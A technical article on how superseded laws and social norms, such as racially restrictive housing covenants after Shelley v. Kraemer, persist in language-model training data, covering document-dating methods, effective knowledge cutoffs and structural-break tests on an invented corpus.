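# Detecting Superseded Laws and Social Norms in AI Training Data

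## What superseded law and norms are, and how they enter training data

Language models learn from text written at many times and in many places, under laws and customs that have since changed. A property deed from 1940, a repealed statute and a textbook chapter on an overruled case can appear in the same training corpus as current law, usually with no mark that they are out of date. A *regime* is the set of laws or shared norms in force in one place over one period. A *superseded rule* is a law or norm that is no longer part of the current regime because a legislature repealed or amended it, a court overruled it or stopped enforcing it, or people widely abandoned it.

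Such text differs from ordinary misinformation. The 1940 deed may have stated the law of 1940 correctly, and a historian or judge may still need it, but a model can repeat its contents as current law.

### Why next-word prediction preserves old rules

Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large corpus. In *post-training*, developers train it further on a much smaller set of example conversations and judgements of its answers, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Most of what a model can state about law and custom comes from pretraining.

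Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its training text, whether or not that text is true. If eight pages in a corpus give a filing deadline as 30 days and two give the amended deadline of 60, the model predicts best by assigning a probability of about 0.8 to 30. Post-training can override that answer, but only if the developers know it is outdated.

Training can filter out wrong answers by itself, but only to a small degree. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied frequencies would assign 50% of its probability to the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned it 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share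 stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size up to 86 million, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the shorter length of the false solutions. An old law resembles the consistent false rule much more than random error, since judges, clerks and textbook writers all stated it the same way. The parallel is loose, because these were tiny models doing algebra and they did favor the truth over one false rule of a different design. Still, it gives no reason to expect training to filter out superseded law.

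*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test that gives a model obvious truths and falsehoods as examples in the prompt, then uses surprising truths and common misconceptions as the test items. Performance swung back and forth during pretraining, so more training did not steadily improve the model's ability to tell what is true from what sounds true.

Low frequency also puts new rules at a disadvantage. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a Russian-language model, describes enlarging the training corpus without getting the expected gains on factual questions. The developers attributed this to the lower relative frequency of each useful fact in the larger mixture. The new version of a rule that changed last year is similarly rare compared with decades of text about the old one.

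### How a rule ends

Explicit repeal is the simplest case, because a legislature names the old law and gives a date. In 1862 Congress passed the Homestead Act, which offered settlers up to 160 acres of public land, and it repealed the act in 1976, according to the California Attorney General's *Housing*, a chapter of case and statute summaries. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a benchmark of legal change in the European Union, includes implicit repeal, where a later act sets, for example, new tax thresholds without mentioning the old ones. It also includes the opposite case, where an extension keeps an act in force past the expiry date printed in it.

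An amendment changes part of a law while the law stays in force. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 originally covered race, colour, religion and national origin. Congress added sex in 1974 and handicap and familial status in 1988, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*. A 1970 leaflet listing four protected characteristics is therefore out of date, even though the act is still in force. The change can be as small as a word. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, gives the example of a 2002 EU directive whose French text required employers to keep records for at least one year, until an official correction made it two.

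Courts can end a rule from an earlier case by rejecting it in a later one, which is called overruling. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) uses a list of 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases from the US Supreme Court between 1789 and 2025. The list includes a precedent only if a majority of the Court expressly said it was overruling it, so it omits the many precedents that later judges narrowed or discredited without expressly overruling them. Higher courts can also reverse lower-court opinions on appeal, and *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that this happens to about 7.8% of them. Overruled and reversed opinions both stay in the law reports with their wording unchanged.

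### Racial covenants

A rule can also lose its force while its text remains in place, as with racial covenants. These are clauses in deeds, or agreements among neighbours, that bar people of certain races from buying, renting or occupying a home. They "run with the land", meaning they purport to bind every later owner as well as the people who signed.

*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun et al., 2025), a study of deeds in Santa Clara County, California, traces American racial covenants to the mid-nineteenth century. They became more common after 1917, when the Supreme Court struck down a Louisville ordinance that segregated housing block by block (*Buchanan v. Warley*). The ruling did not cover private contracts, which could still impose segregation. In 1926 the Court dismissed a challenge to one such contract in *Corrigan v. Buckley*, reasoning that the Constitution restrains governments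 and not private individuals. It did not decide whether a judge who enforces the contract is acting for the government.

In 1911, 30 of the 39 owners along part of Labadie Avenue in St. Louis signed an agreement to keep out anyone "not of the Caucasian race" for 50 years. The Shelleys, a Black couple, bought a house there in August 1945 without knowing of the agreement, and neighbours sued to remove them. *Shelley v. Kraemer*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court on 3 May 1948, held that the agreement itself violated no constitutional right as long as owners kept to it voluntarily, but that a state court that enforced it denied the buyers the equal protection of the laws. This distinction between voluntary compliance and court enforcement matters a good deal for anyone labelling text.

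The ruling left open whether neighbours could sue a seller for money instead. Over the next five years, Missouri and Oklahoma courts allowed such suits, while Michigan and California courts refused them. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the split in *Barrows v. Jackson* (1953). Neighbours in Los Angeles had demanded $11,600 from an owner who sold without passing on the restriction and let non-white residents move in. The Court held that awarding damages would be state coercion, just as an eviction order would. The Fair Housing Act made the covenants illegal in 1968, but the words remained in the records. In 2021, California ordered all 58 of its counties to find and redact them while keeping the originals.

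The law on racially restrictive covenants did not end on a single date. Courts would remove a buyer of an excluded race until 1948, a Missouri seller who broke the covenant could owe damages until 1953, and owners could lawfully write such a clause until 1968. Anyone dating a superseded rule has to specify which legal proposition they mean.

Social norms are harder to date than laws because they have no official date. Surani and colleagues found fewer new covenants after *Shelley*, but owners kept writing them well after 1948. Until 1950, the ethics code of the National Association of Real Estate Boards required agents to steer minority buyers away from white neighbourhoods. Although the deletion of that rule can be dated, the attitude behind it faded over decades and at different speeds in different places. Vocabulary changes in the same way. The Supreme Court's 1948 opinion calls the buyers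 "Negroes", which was then an ordinary and respectful word, and no statute marks when that changed.

### Old law for old facts, and rules that come back

A superseded rule can still be correct after its end date, because courts often apply old law to old events. Under the U.S. Code's *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2023), a repealed federal statute still counts as in force for penalties and liabilities that people incurred under it, unless the repealing act expressly provides otherwise. Britain's *Interpretation Act 1978* likewise preserves the effects a law had before its repeal, unless a contrary intention appears.

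*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) is a benchmark of Thai court decisions, about half of which cite law that has since changed. In one case, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused the claim in 2014 because the text then in force, from 1999, did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 text does list them. A model that uses the current text answers that the sister may collect, which is right for a death today but wrong for the 2014 case.

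Whether an old law still applies depends on the country. In Bangladesh, many colonial statutes remain in force, including the Penal Code of 1860. *BLAD* (2026), a dataset of Bangladeshi acts from 1799 to 2025, lists 1,280 as active and 203 as repealed. For that reason, *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026) removed repealed provisions from its legal corpus but deliberately kept old statutes that are still in force. *LegalOne* (2026) limited outdated norms in its training data partly by keeping legal documents from the past five years. An age limit like this is easy to apply and will remove many superseded laws, but applied to Bangladeshi statutes, it would also remove most of those still in force.

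Even a single sentence can be partly enforceable and partly not. Long before *Shelley*, California courts refused to enforce agreements against *selling* to members of particular races, because state law disfavoured restraints on sale. The dispute there was over agreements against *occupying*. If a covenant barred both, its ban on sale was therefore unenforceable in California at a time when other states might have enforced the whole covenant.

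Superseded rules can also return to force. In 1964 California voters passed Proposition 14, which overrode the state's fair housing laws by adding to the state constitution an owner's right to refuse, at their absolute discretion, to sell or rent to anyone. The state's supreme court struck it down in 1966, and the US Supreme Court affirmed that decision in 1967. A timeline with a single change from old law to new would misdescribe those years. However, cancelling a repeal doesn't always restore the earlier law. Under the UK's *Interpretation Act 1978*, the earlier law is not revived unless Parliament adds words to revive it.

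### Asserting and reporting

Two passages can contain the same clause and do opposite work. Surani and colleagues reproduce a 1940 deed with the line "No persons not of the Caucasian Race shall be allowed to occupy". That is an *asserting passage*: it states a superseded rule as if it were valid. The *Shelley* opinion quotes a very similar clause from 1911 in order to explain why courts may not enforce it. That is a *reporting passage*: it describes, quotes or criticises the rule as belonging to the past. (When a legal text describes a covenant that is unenforceable but still formally on the record, the second label fits as long as the reader can tell that the clause no longer binds.)

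The distinction matters because passages that report a rule are often the best evidence in the training data that the rule has ended. A filter that deletes every mention of racial covenants removes *Shelley* as well as the deeds. Offensive legal text is also often quotation. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022), which presents a 256-gigabyte collection of legal and administrative documents, reports that explicit slurs in modern legal writing mostly appear in quotations, for instance where a judge sets out the evidence in a discrimination case. Simple word lists cannot distinguish quotation from direct use.

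Henderson and colleagues also point out that processing can cause a model to train on a quoted clause as though someone were asserting it. A model reads text in windows of limited length, 512 tokens for some models of that period. If a long quotation fills most of the window, the sentence that frames it as a quotation may fall outside. Longer windows reduce the problem, but any step that cuts documents into pieces can bring it back.

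### Where the old text comes from

Case law is an obvious source of superseded law, since courts publish opinions permanently and later rulings do not change the earlier text. Collections of statutes are another source when they keep every version. The raw French dataset of consolidated legislation contains repealed articles beside those in force, and *Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (2026) had to filter on a status field to remove them. Where a dataset lacks such a field, or holds only the text as first published, it does not show which text is still in force. Gracia searched a public training set of EU law for passages that the EU had later corrected. For 1,989 of the 2,082 corrections that the search could test (95.5%), the uncorrected text was still present, and Gracia found no correction notices in the files checked.

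Digitised books bring in older material in bulk. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library, about 242 billion tokens. Developers have used it to build models deliberately limited to knowledge of the past, but also as a source of long documents for K2-V2, a present-day reasoning model. Archives are a more uneven source. Santa Clara County alone holds more than 24 million property records, some from the 1850s, yet California deeds are not publicly available at scale. A covenant is therefore more likely to enter training data through a court opinion, a book or a local history page than through the deed itself.

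Web pages cause a different problem because they often carry no date of writing. A corpus usually records the *crawl date* instead, the day on which software collected the page, which may be decades after the text was written. Copies make the problem worse. Gracia found at least 124 corrected EU errors repeated on pages in a large web dataset, 113 of them outside the EU's own sites, where no official correction will reach them. (A single AI model did the readings in that study, and a law student checked only the published examples.) Retrospective pages can also add mistakes. For example, the California Attorney General's chapter lists *Hurd v. Hodge*, a 1948 companion case to *Shelley*, under 1967.

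### Two kinds of change

When regimes change, both the frequency of different inputs and the right answers to them can change. Let *x* be an input, such as a question or the facts of a case, and *y* the answer. P(*x*) is how often each input turns up, and P(*y*|*x*) is the probability that *y* is the right answer given *x*. *Temporal shift* means any difference between a model's training data and the later data on which people use it.

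Sometimes only P(*x*) changes. People write more about online tenancy applications than they did in 1950 and less about coal deliveries, but a correct 1950 answer about how to measure a room is still correct. In other cases P(*y*|*x*) changes, which is called *concept drift*. In the Thai sister's claim, for example, the answer to the same question about the same family is "no" under the 1999 text and "yes" under the 2015 text.

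To see why concept drift is the harder case, suppose that a share *w* of the training text that answers a question comes from the old regime. A model that fits this text well will learn the mixture

P_train(*y*|*x*) = *w* · P_old(*y*|*x*) + (1 − *w*) · P_new(*y*|*x*).

If only P(*x*) has changed, the two terms on the right agree and *w* drops out. The old examples are still correct, though they may appear in the wrong proportions. If the right answer has flipped, the model gives the old answer with probability *w*, and collecting ten times as much text in the same proportions does not change *w*. The old examples now do harm. Their wording may be identical to that of examples written after the change, so a developer cannot find them by looking for unusual words, and someone has to consult the legal record.

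The conflict arises because P(*y*|*x*) leaves out *d*, the date or regime that a question concerns. Conditioning on *d* could resolve it. In the Thai example, P(*y*|*x*) changed but P(*y*|*x*, *d*) did not, because a question has only one right answer once the date is given.

Gracia's tests of five models fit this account. When the models saw the original and corrected versions of a passage side by side without labels, they picked the corrected one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each version had a date and a label marked the correction, the figure rose to 93%. But the label made the answer almost obvious, and it was in the prompt. The experiment did not test whether dates in the training text would help as much.

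### An invented corpus

Real corpora are too large and messy for calculations by hand, so this example uses an invented corpus of 800 documents about housing, with 100 from each five-year period between 1928 and 1967. Some of the documents assert that a racial covenant binds the owner of a property. The figures are not evidence of how common such documents really were.

| Period | Documents | Assert that the clause binds |
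|---|---|---|
| 1928–1932 | 100 | 30 |
| 1933–1937 | 100 | 32 |
| 1938–1942 | 100 | 29 |
| 1943–1947 | 100 | 31 |
| 1948–1952 | 100 | 8 |
| 1953–1957 | 100 | 6 |
| 1958–1962 | 100 | 7 |
| 1963–1967 | 100 | 5 |

The rule is asserted in 148 documents, 122 of them from before 1948. The average falls from 30.5 per hundred documents in the first four periods to 6.5 in the last four. That fall is a change in P(*x*), in what people wrote, and can be seen by counting. P(*y*|*x*) changed with the ruling of 3 May 1948, after which the answer to "will a court enforce this clause?" became no. The two changes roughly coincide here because the numbers were chosen that way, but they can happen at different times. The 26 later documents still assert the rule after the courts had stopped enforcing it, and a model with no dates cannot tell them from the other 122.

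## Working out the date of a document and of the rule it states

To tell whether a passage states a superseded rule, someone has to know when its author wrote it and when the rule stopped applying. A training corpus often records only the crawl date, and a pipeline that uses this as the date of the text will treat a 1935 deed as a modern document.

### Four dates for one deed

Suppose a seller in St. Louis signed a deed in June 1935 with a clause barring non-white occupants for 50 years. The county put the text online in 2020, and a crawler collected the page in 2021. Including June 1985, when the clause was set to expire, the deed has four dates, each with a different source.

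| Date | Answer for the deed | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| When software crawled the page | 2021 | Corpus metadata |
| When the text was written or published | 1935 (online in 2020) | The deed or the county's index |
| What period the text discusses | 1935 to 1985 | The wording of the clause |
| When the rule was in force | Until 3 May 1948 | Court decisions |

The date in the last row applies to removing a buyer; for damages against the seller, it would be 1953. A developer who relied on the crawl date would label the clause as current law, and one who relied on the clause's wording would treat it as binding for 37 years after courts stopped enforcing it.

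*It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how software answers questions about time, lists dating a document and estimating its "focus time" (the period the text is about) as separate tasks. Neither task yields the fourth date, which isn't in the document.

The second date can also mean either the date of writing or the date of printing, because publishers reissue old texts. *SiDiaC-v.2.0* (2026), a historical corpus of Sinhala, had clear issue dates from a library, but an author might have written a book centuries before the printed version, so the dates of writing came from a reference work. For superseded law, the date of writing is usually the one that matters, since a 1950 reprint of an 1890 treatise still contains the law of 1890 unless an editor revised the text.

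### Crawl dates

Crawl dates are the easiest evidence to obtain, because the crawler has already recorded them. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) used them in *DATEDGPT* to train twelve small language models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They wanted to test stock prediction with models that could not have seen the outcome. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages that records when the web archive Common Crawl collected each page. Sorting the pages by year gave them twelve training sets of about 100 billion tokens each.

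This method guarantees that a model never sees text collected after its cutoff. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish when the text was written, because a crawl date is only the latest possible date.

That was enough for a test of stock prediction, but it is much less useful for finding old law, because a crawl date only shows that a text was written no later than that date. If a rule changed in 2018, every page collected in 2015 predates the change, but a page collected in 2024 could have been written before or after it.

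### Catalogues, authors and a model's memory

In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) used catalogue records, authors' lifespans and a language model to estimate when books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly older books, were written. They took English-language writers born between 1750 and 1940 from the open database Wikidata and matched them to names in Gutenberg's catalogue, allowing for small differences in spelling. They then gave a language model each book's title and author and asked for the year it was written.

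To measure accuracy, the researchers dated 1,054 works by hand from sources such as library records.

| Model | Within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 84% |

GPT-4o's errors were usually large, since widening the tolerance from one year to ten raised its score by only two points. The comparison also favours GPT-4o somewhat, because the researchers rechecked their own dates only for the works it had got wrong, and then accepted either the old or the new date as correct.

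Author lifespans should help by ruling out wild answers. To estimate how much, Fittschen and colleagues left out answers more than 50 years off, which raised Llama's scores to 70% and 88%. (The matching figures for GPT-4o can't both be right as printed, since they put 96% of answers within one year and only 94% within ten.)

The team used Llama's dates to sort books into five periods of 30 to 70 years and trained a separate model on each, so errors of a few years mattered little. Tracking legal change requires more accurate dates, because an error of ten years can move a text from 1943 to 1953, across the ruling in *Shelley*. The method also relies on the model's training data containing information about the book, and Fittschen and colleagues doubt that it would work on less well-documented texts. A county deed or a leaflet for tenants is less well documented than almost anything in Project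 Gutenberg.

### Dating from the words themselves

Where no catalogue helps, the vocabulary of a text is evidence of its age. *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (2026) recounts an early method by Kumar and colleagues from 2011, which compares the word frequencies of an undated document with those of text from known periods. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

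D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*w*) log [P(*w*) / Q(*w*)]

Here P(*w*) is the share of word *w* in the document, Q(*w*) is its share in text from one period, and the sum runs over all words. The divergence is zero when the shares match, and it grows when the document often uses words that were rare in that period. In tests on Gutenberg books and Wikipedia biographies, this approach had a median error of 23 years, compared with 50 years for a simple baseline.

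*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models imitate English prose from 1831 to 1930, includes a more recent date predictor. The researchers built it to judge whether an answer meant to sound like prose from 1880, for example, sounded right for the period. They took 66,000 short passages, 2,000 from each decade from the 1700s to the 2020s, and trained a text classifier to assign a probability to each of 36 ten-year bins. No author appeared in both the training and the test passages, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising an individual's style.

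The training target for each passage was a bell curve centred on the true year, with a standard deviation of 15 years. A guess that missed by one decade therefore cost the classifier much less than a guess that missed by ten. To score a prediction, the team used the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ [F(*t*) − 1(*t* ≥ *y*)]² d*t*

F(*t*) is the probability that the classifier assigns to dates up to *t*, *y* is the true date, and the second term is 1 from *y* onwards and 0 before it. If a classifier puts all its probability on one year, the score is its error in years. A prediction spread over several years scores above zero even when it is centred on the true date. The average score on unseen passages from 1831 to 1930 was 16.7 years, which is too coarse to tell whether a single passage was written before or after a ruling unless the two are decades apart.

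Underwood and colleagues don't take the predicted date at face value. A prediction of 1907 for a passage from 1880 means little until one knows what the classifier predicts for other genuine passages from around 1880. They therefore rank each answer's error against the errors on authentic passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date. If a model's imitations were indistinguishable from real prose, these percentile ranks would spread evenly between 0 and 1. The date-fidelity score measures how far they depart from an even spread:

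*f* = 100 · [1 − max(0, *W* − *W*₀) / (0.5 − *W*₀)]

*W* is the distance between the observed ranks and an even spread, and *W*₀ is the distance that real passages show by chance in a sample of the same size. If every answer sounded more modern than all the real passages, *W* would be 0.5 and the score would be 0.

The same ranking could help to check catalogue dates, though this use is untested. If a volume is catalogued as 1882 but its passages sound later than nearly all genuine prose of the 1880s, someone should check the title page. One risk is that lawyers copy old wording, so a deed from 1960 may read like one from 1920. Another is that recent models imitate period style very well. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 out of 100 on date fidelity, so the predictor could misdate machine-written pastiche in a corpus.

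A filter for anachronisms checks only whether a document contains anything too recent for its supposed date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) built one for a *vintage model*, a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date, in this case the end of 1930. Their classifier uses n-grams, which are runs of consecutive words. For example, the phrase "United Nations" in a document supposedly from 1925 is a sign that the date is wrong or that someone added text later.

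Such a filter catches recent text with an early date, but it can't catch old text with a recent date, because most old words remain in use. People looking for superseded law more often need to catch the second kind. Anachronisms can still set the earliest possible date for a page, and the crawl date sets the latest. For example, a page that cites *Shelley*, decided in May 1948, can't be older than that.

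### How wrong dates get in

Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a cutoff date, are a good test of document dating because any knowledge of later events reveals a mistake. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff. When asked about the American Civil Rights Act, an early version correctly gave its year as 1964.

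The researchers traced the answer to a probable source, a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. Nearly 98% of the training text came from Harvard Library's digitised books, whose catalogue gives each item a primary date. For a single book that is the year of printing, but for a serial it may be the year the series began. The *Journal* began in 1789, and the passage mentions the Voting Rights Act of 1965, so the catalogue date was at least 176 years too early.

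In another case, the model gave 1918 as the founding year of Czechoslovakia. The likely source was *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. Luo and colleagues could not find the source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

Dating a whole serial by its first volume is especially troublesome for legal text, because law reports, annual volumes of statutes and legislative journals are all serials. A pipeline that does this will mistake recent law for very old law.

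Even a correct date for a book may not fit every page in it. Levine and colleagues note that modern text can enter a historical corpus through later introductions and footnotes, as well as through faulty date metadata. For example, an editor may explain in the preface to a reprinted treatise that the law has changed. The preface is then a reporting passage, followed by several hundred pages of asserting ones, and a single date for the volume will be wrong for one or the other. Levine and colleagues also found that modern AI systems for reading scanned pages tend to insert modern facts into the transcription.

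The filter meant to remove anachronisms from the talkie language models' training data missed a good deal. An early model with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues measured such leaks with 1,744 questions about events between 1700 and 2025. A strict score required the right year and some correct information not in the question, while a relaxed score did not require the year. For events after its cutoff, the instruction-tuned talkie scored 0.0% on the strict measure and 0.9% on the relaxed one. The leakiest version of TypewriterLM scored 0.1% and 0.6%.

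These rates are less reassuring than they look, because the models also failed to recall most events from before their cutoffs. That version of TypewriterLM scored 6.2% on the strict measure for events before 1913, and talkie scored 34.5% for events before its own cutoff. With recall this low, the questions will detect only a fraction of the late text in a model's corpus. The questions also cover only events, and Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have leaked in unnoticed.

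### Stated and effective cutoffs

Misdated text affects ordinary models as well. Developers usually announce a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which the training data is meant to contain nothing. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, asked whether a model's knowledge of a particular source really reaches that date. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them:

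PPL = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)]

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the *N* tokens of a text, so lower is better. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

For models trained only on the Pile, an open dataset, the effective cutoff matched the dataset's March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model fitted versions from mid-2019 best. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

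"Dated Data" gives two reasons why a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff suggests. Web crawls contain a lot of old text, so a 2023 crawl includes copies of Wikipedia pages from as early as 2016. Deduplication software also misses many of these copies because they differ slightly in spacing or citation numbers. Deduplication can even make a model more outdated. The Pile included a 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and a model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile had an earlier effective cutoff.

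The same is largely true of a statute that many websites have copied in different versions. Cheng and colleagues imagine a user who asks a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, unaware that its version of the tax code dates from 2022. They tested their method on Wikipedia and newspaper articles, not statutes. It gave consistent results with as few as 100 pages, so a developer with dated versions of a hundred statutes could try it on law.

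The gap persists in newer models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Wikipedia test on five of them, all with data up to December 2023, and estimated cutoffs between September 2018 and November 2020. The paper also tried a different probe, which gives a model the words "In [year] there" and finds the first year for which the model is more likely to continue with "is" or "will" than with "was". Across 13 models, this probe missed the end of the training data by an average of 10 months, compared with 2.7 years for the Wikipedia test.

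Van Adrichem and colleagues count both gaps as errors in estimating when the training data ends, and the verb probe is better for that purpose. But part of the Wikipedia gap is real, since the models may have learned mostly from old versions of those pages, which someone worried about amended laws needs to know.

Other tests find that knowledge extends to the stated cutoff or a little beyond it. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about financial facts that first became public in that month. They looked for the month in which a model's accuracy finished falling to a low level. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, that month matched the stated cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra it was June 2026, although OpenAI states a cutoff of 30 April. One explanation for such overruns, given in *Pitfalls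 in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), is that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while data that developers later collect from users contains some newer information.

These findings are compatible with the Wikipedia results. A fact that first appeared in June 2026 has no older version for a model to repeat, whereas an amended statute does. A model can therefore give last month's interest rate correctly and still repeat a filing deadline that a legislature changed five years ago. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) also estimates cutoffs by testing models on recent events, so it is likely to miss the same problem.

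### Recording a range

Every dating method leaves some doubt, so a practical entry gives the earliest and latest plausible dates of writing, the confidence that the true date lies between them, and the evidence for each limit. Each passage should have its own entry, because a preface and the treatise it introduces can have different dates. The dates of the rule itself need a separate entry because they come from the legal record.

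Scholars of ancient papyri already record dates as intervals. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), a study of machine-read Greek papyri, draws on a catalogue in which 55,410 documents have a date interval. The study used the midpoint of each interval to train its dating models but tested them only on documents with intervals of 100 years or less, because a wider interval is too imprecise to check a prediction against.

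The midpoint of a date range can mislead when a rule changed within the range. Suppose the wording of an undated leaflet suggests, with 90% confidence, that it was written between the start of 1940 and the end of 1955. The midpoint is 1 January 1948, four months before *Shelley*, so a pipeline that kept only this date would file the leaflet under the old law. But if all dates in the range are equally likely, the chance that the leaflet predates the ruling is only 52%, so it should be labelled "unresolved". If a reader then notices that the leaflet cites a case from 1951, the earliest possible date becomes 1951, which is after the ruling.

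A passage counts as earlier than a change only if its latest possible date falls before the change, and as later only if its earliest possible date falls after it. Any other passage needs more evidence or a human reader. The confidence figures also need testing against documents of known date, where about nine in ten of the ranges marked 90% should contain the true date. The rule for sorting passages is still only a proposal. Yan, Fittschen, Luo and their colleagues all sorted their training text by a single date per document, and there seems to be no published test of training on date ranges.

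## Locating a change of regime with structural-break and change-point tests

Once the documents in a corpus have dates, someone can count how often a rule appears in each period and look for when the count changed. A *change point*, which economists call a *structural break*, is the moment when the process generating a series of observations changes. The legal record gives the date of a repeal or a ruling, so methods for finding change points are most useful for norms that faded without an official act. They can also show whether people's writing followed a change in the law.

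### What to count

The most direct series to test is the share of documents in each period that assert the rule, as in the invented corpus of 800 housing documents. Computing that share requires separating passages that assert the rule from those that report it. If the software that does this makes more mistakes on older prose, its errors alone can create a break in the series.

Topic proportions can be computed without such labels. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each document as a mixture of them, for example 60% property and 40% litigation. Tracking these proportions over time shows what people wrote about but not which side they took, so a "covenant" topic could have the same share whether lawyers were drafting covenants or attacking them.

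Word associations are more relevant to the legal question. A developer could track how often "covenant" appears near "void" or "unenforceable" and how often it appears near "binding". This takes little computation, but it depends on choosing the right words, and legal vocabulary also changes for reasons other than changes in the law.

The last option is document embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Embeddings can reveal changes that nobody thought to count. But a break in the embeddings doesn't show what changed, so someone has to read documents from before and after it to find out.

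All four series measure P(*x*), so a break in any of them is only indirect evidence of a change in P(*y*|*x*).

### Testing a date chosen in advance

The simplest test takes a date as given and asks whether the data before and after it differ by more than chance would explain. The economist Gregory Chow applied this idea to time series in 1960. One fits a regression to the whole series and adds up the squared errors (SSE), then fits it separately before and after the date *T*₁ and adds up the errors of both fits (SSE(*T*₁)). In the notation of Hansen (2012), in the lecture notes *Structural Breaks*, the test statistic is

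F(*T*₁) = [(SSE − SSE(*T*₁)) / *k*] / [SSE(*T*₁) / (*n* − *m*)]

where *k* is the number of coefficients that may change, *n* the number of observations and *m* the number of coefficients in the model with a break. A large value means that splitting the series at *T*₁ improved the fit a good deal.

For a share of documents, the natural equivalent is a likelihood ratio. If *a* out of *n* documents assert the rule, the log-likelihood at the best-fitting share is

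ℓ(*a*, *n*) = *a* ln(*a*/*n*) + (*n* − *a*) ln(1 − *a*/*n*)

and the statistic for a break is

LR = 2 [ℓ(before) + ℓ(after) − ℓ(all)].

In the invented corpus, 122 of the 400 documents before 1948 assert that the covenant binds, and 26 of the 400 from 1948 onwards do. The calculation for a break after the fourth period is therefore:

- before: 122 ln 0.305 + 278 ln 0.695 = −246.0
- after: 26 ln 0.065 + 374 ln 0.935 = −96.2
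- all: 148 ln 0.185 + 652 ln 0.815 = −383.1
- LR = 2 × (−246.0 − 96.2 + 383.1) = 81.8

If the share had been constant, the statistic for one fixed date would exceed about 3.8 only 5% of the time, so a value of 82 is very strong evidence that it changed.

That threshold is valid only if the date came from outside the data. Hansen (1992) uses the oil shock of 1974 as an example. Economists picked that year because they had already seen output slow down after it, so a standard test could no longer show whether the shock had an effect. A developer can use the ordinary threshold if they take 3 May 1948 from the law reports before looking at any counts, but not if they plot the counts, notice a fall and then look for a ruling.

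### Searching for an unknown date

When no date is given, one can calculate the statistic for every candidate date and keep the largest. Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, but Hansen notes that researchers made little use of it for decades because nobody knew how large the maximum would be by chance. Applied to the invented corpus, it gives:

| Break at the start of | LR statistic |
|---|---|
| 1933 | 9 |
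| 1938 | 25 |
| 1943 | 43 |
| 1948 | 82 |
| 1953 | 57 |
| 1958 | 33 |
| 1963 | 18 |

The largest value is at 1948, so that is the estimated date. The values for neighbouring dates are also high, because a split at 1943 or 1953 still puts most documents on the correct side.

The maximum needs a higher threshold because each candidate date is another chance for a large value to appear by luck. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how much higher. Ordinary theory fails because the break date has no meaning if there was no break. When nothing changed, the largest statistic behaves in large samples like

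sup ‖B(*u*)‖² / [*u*(1 − *u*)]

where *u* is the fraction of the data before the break and B(*u*) is a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero. With several coefficients, B has one path for each.

The denominator approaches zero at both ends, so researchers usually leave out the first and last 15% of the sample. With this trimming, Andrews (2003), a correction published under the same title, gives a 5% threshold of 8.68 for one coefficient, compared with 3.79 for a single fixed date. The 1% threshold is 12.16. For ten coefficients, the 5% threshold rises to 27.13, so testing ten coefficients together makes a change in only one of them harder to detect.

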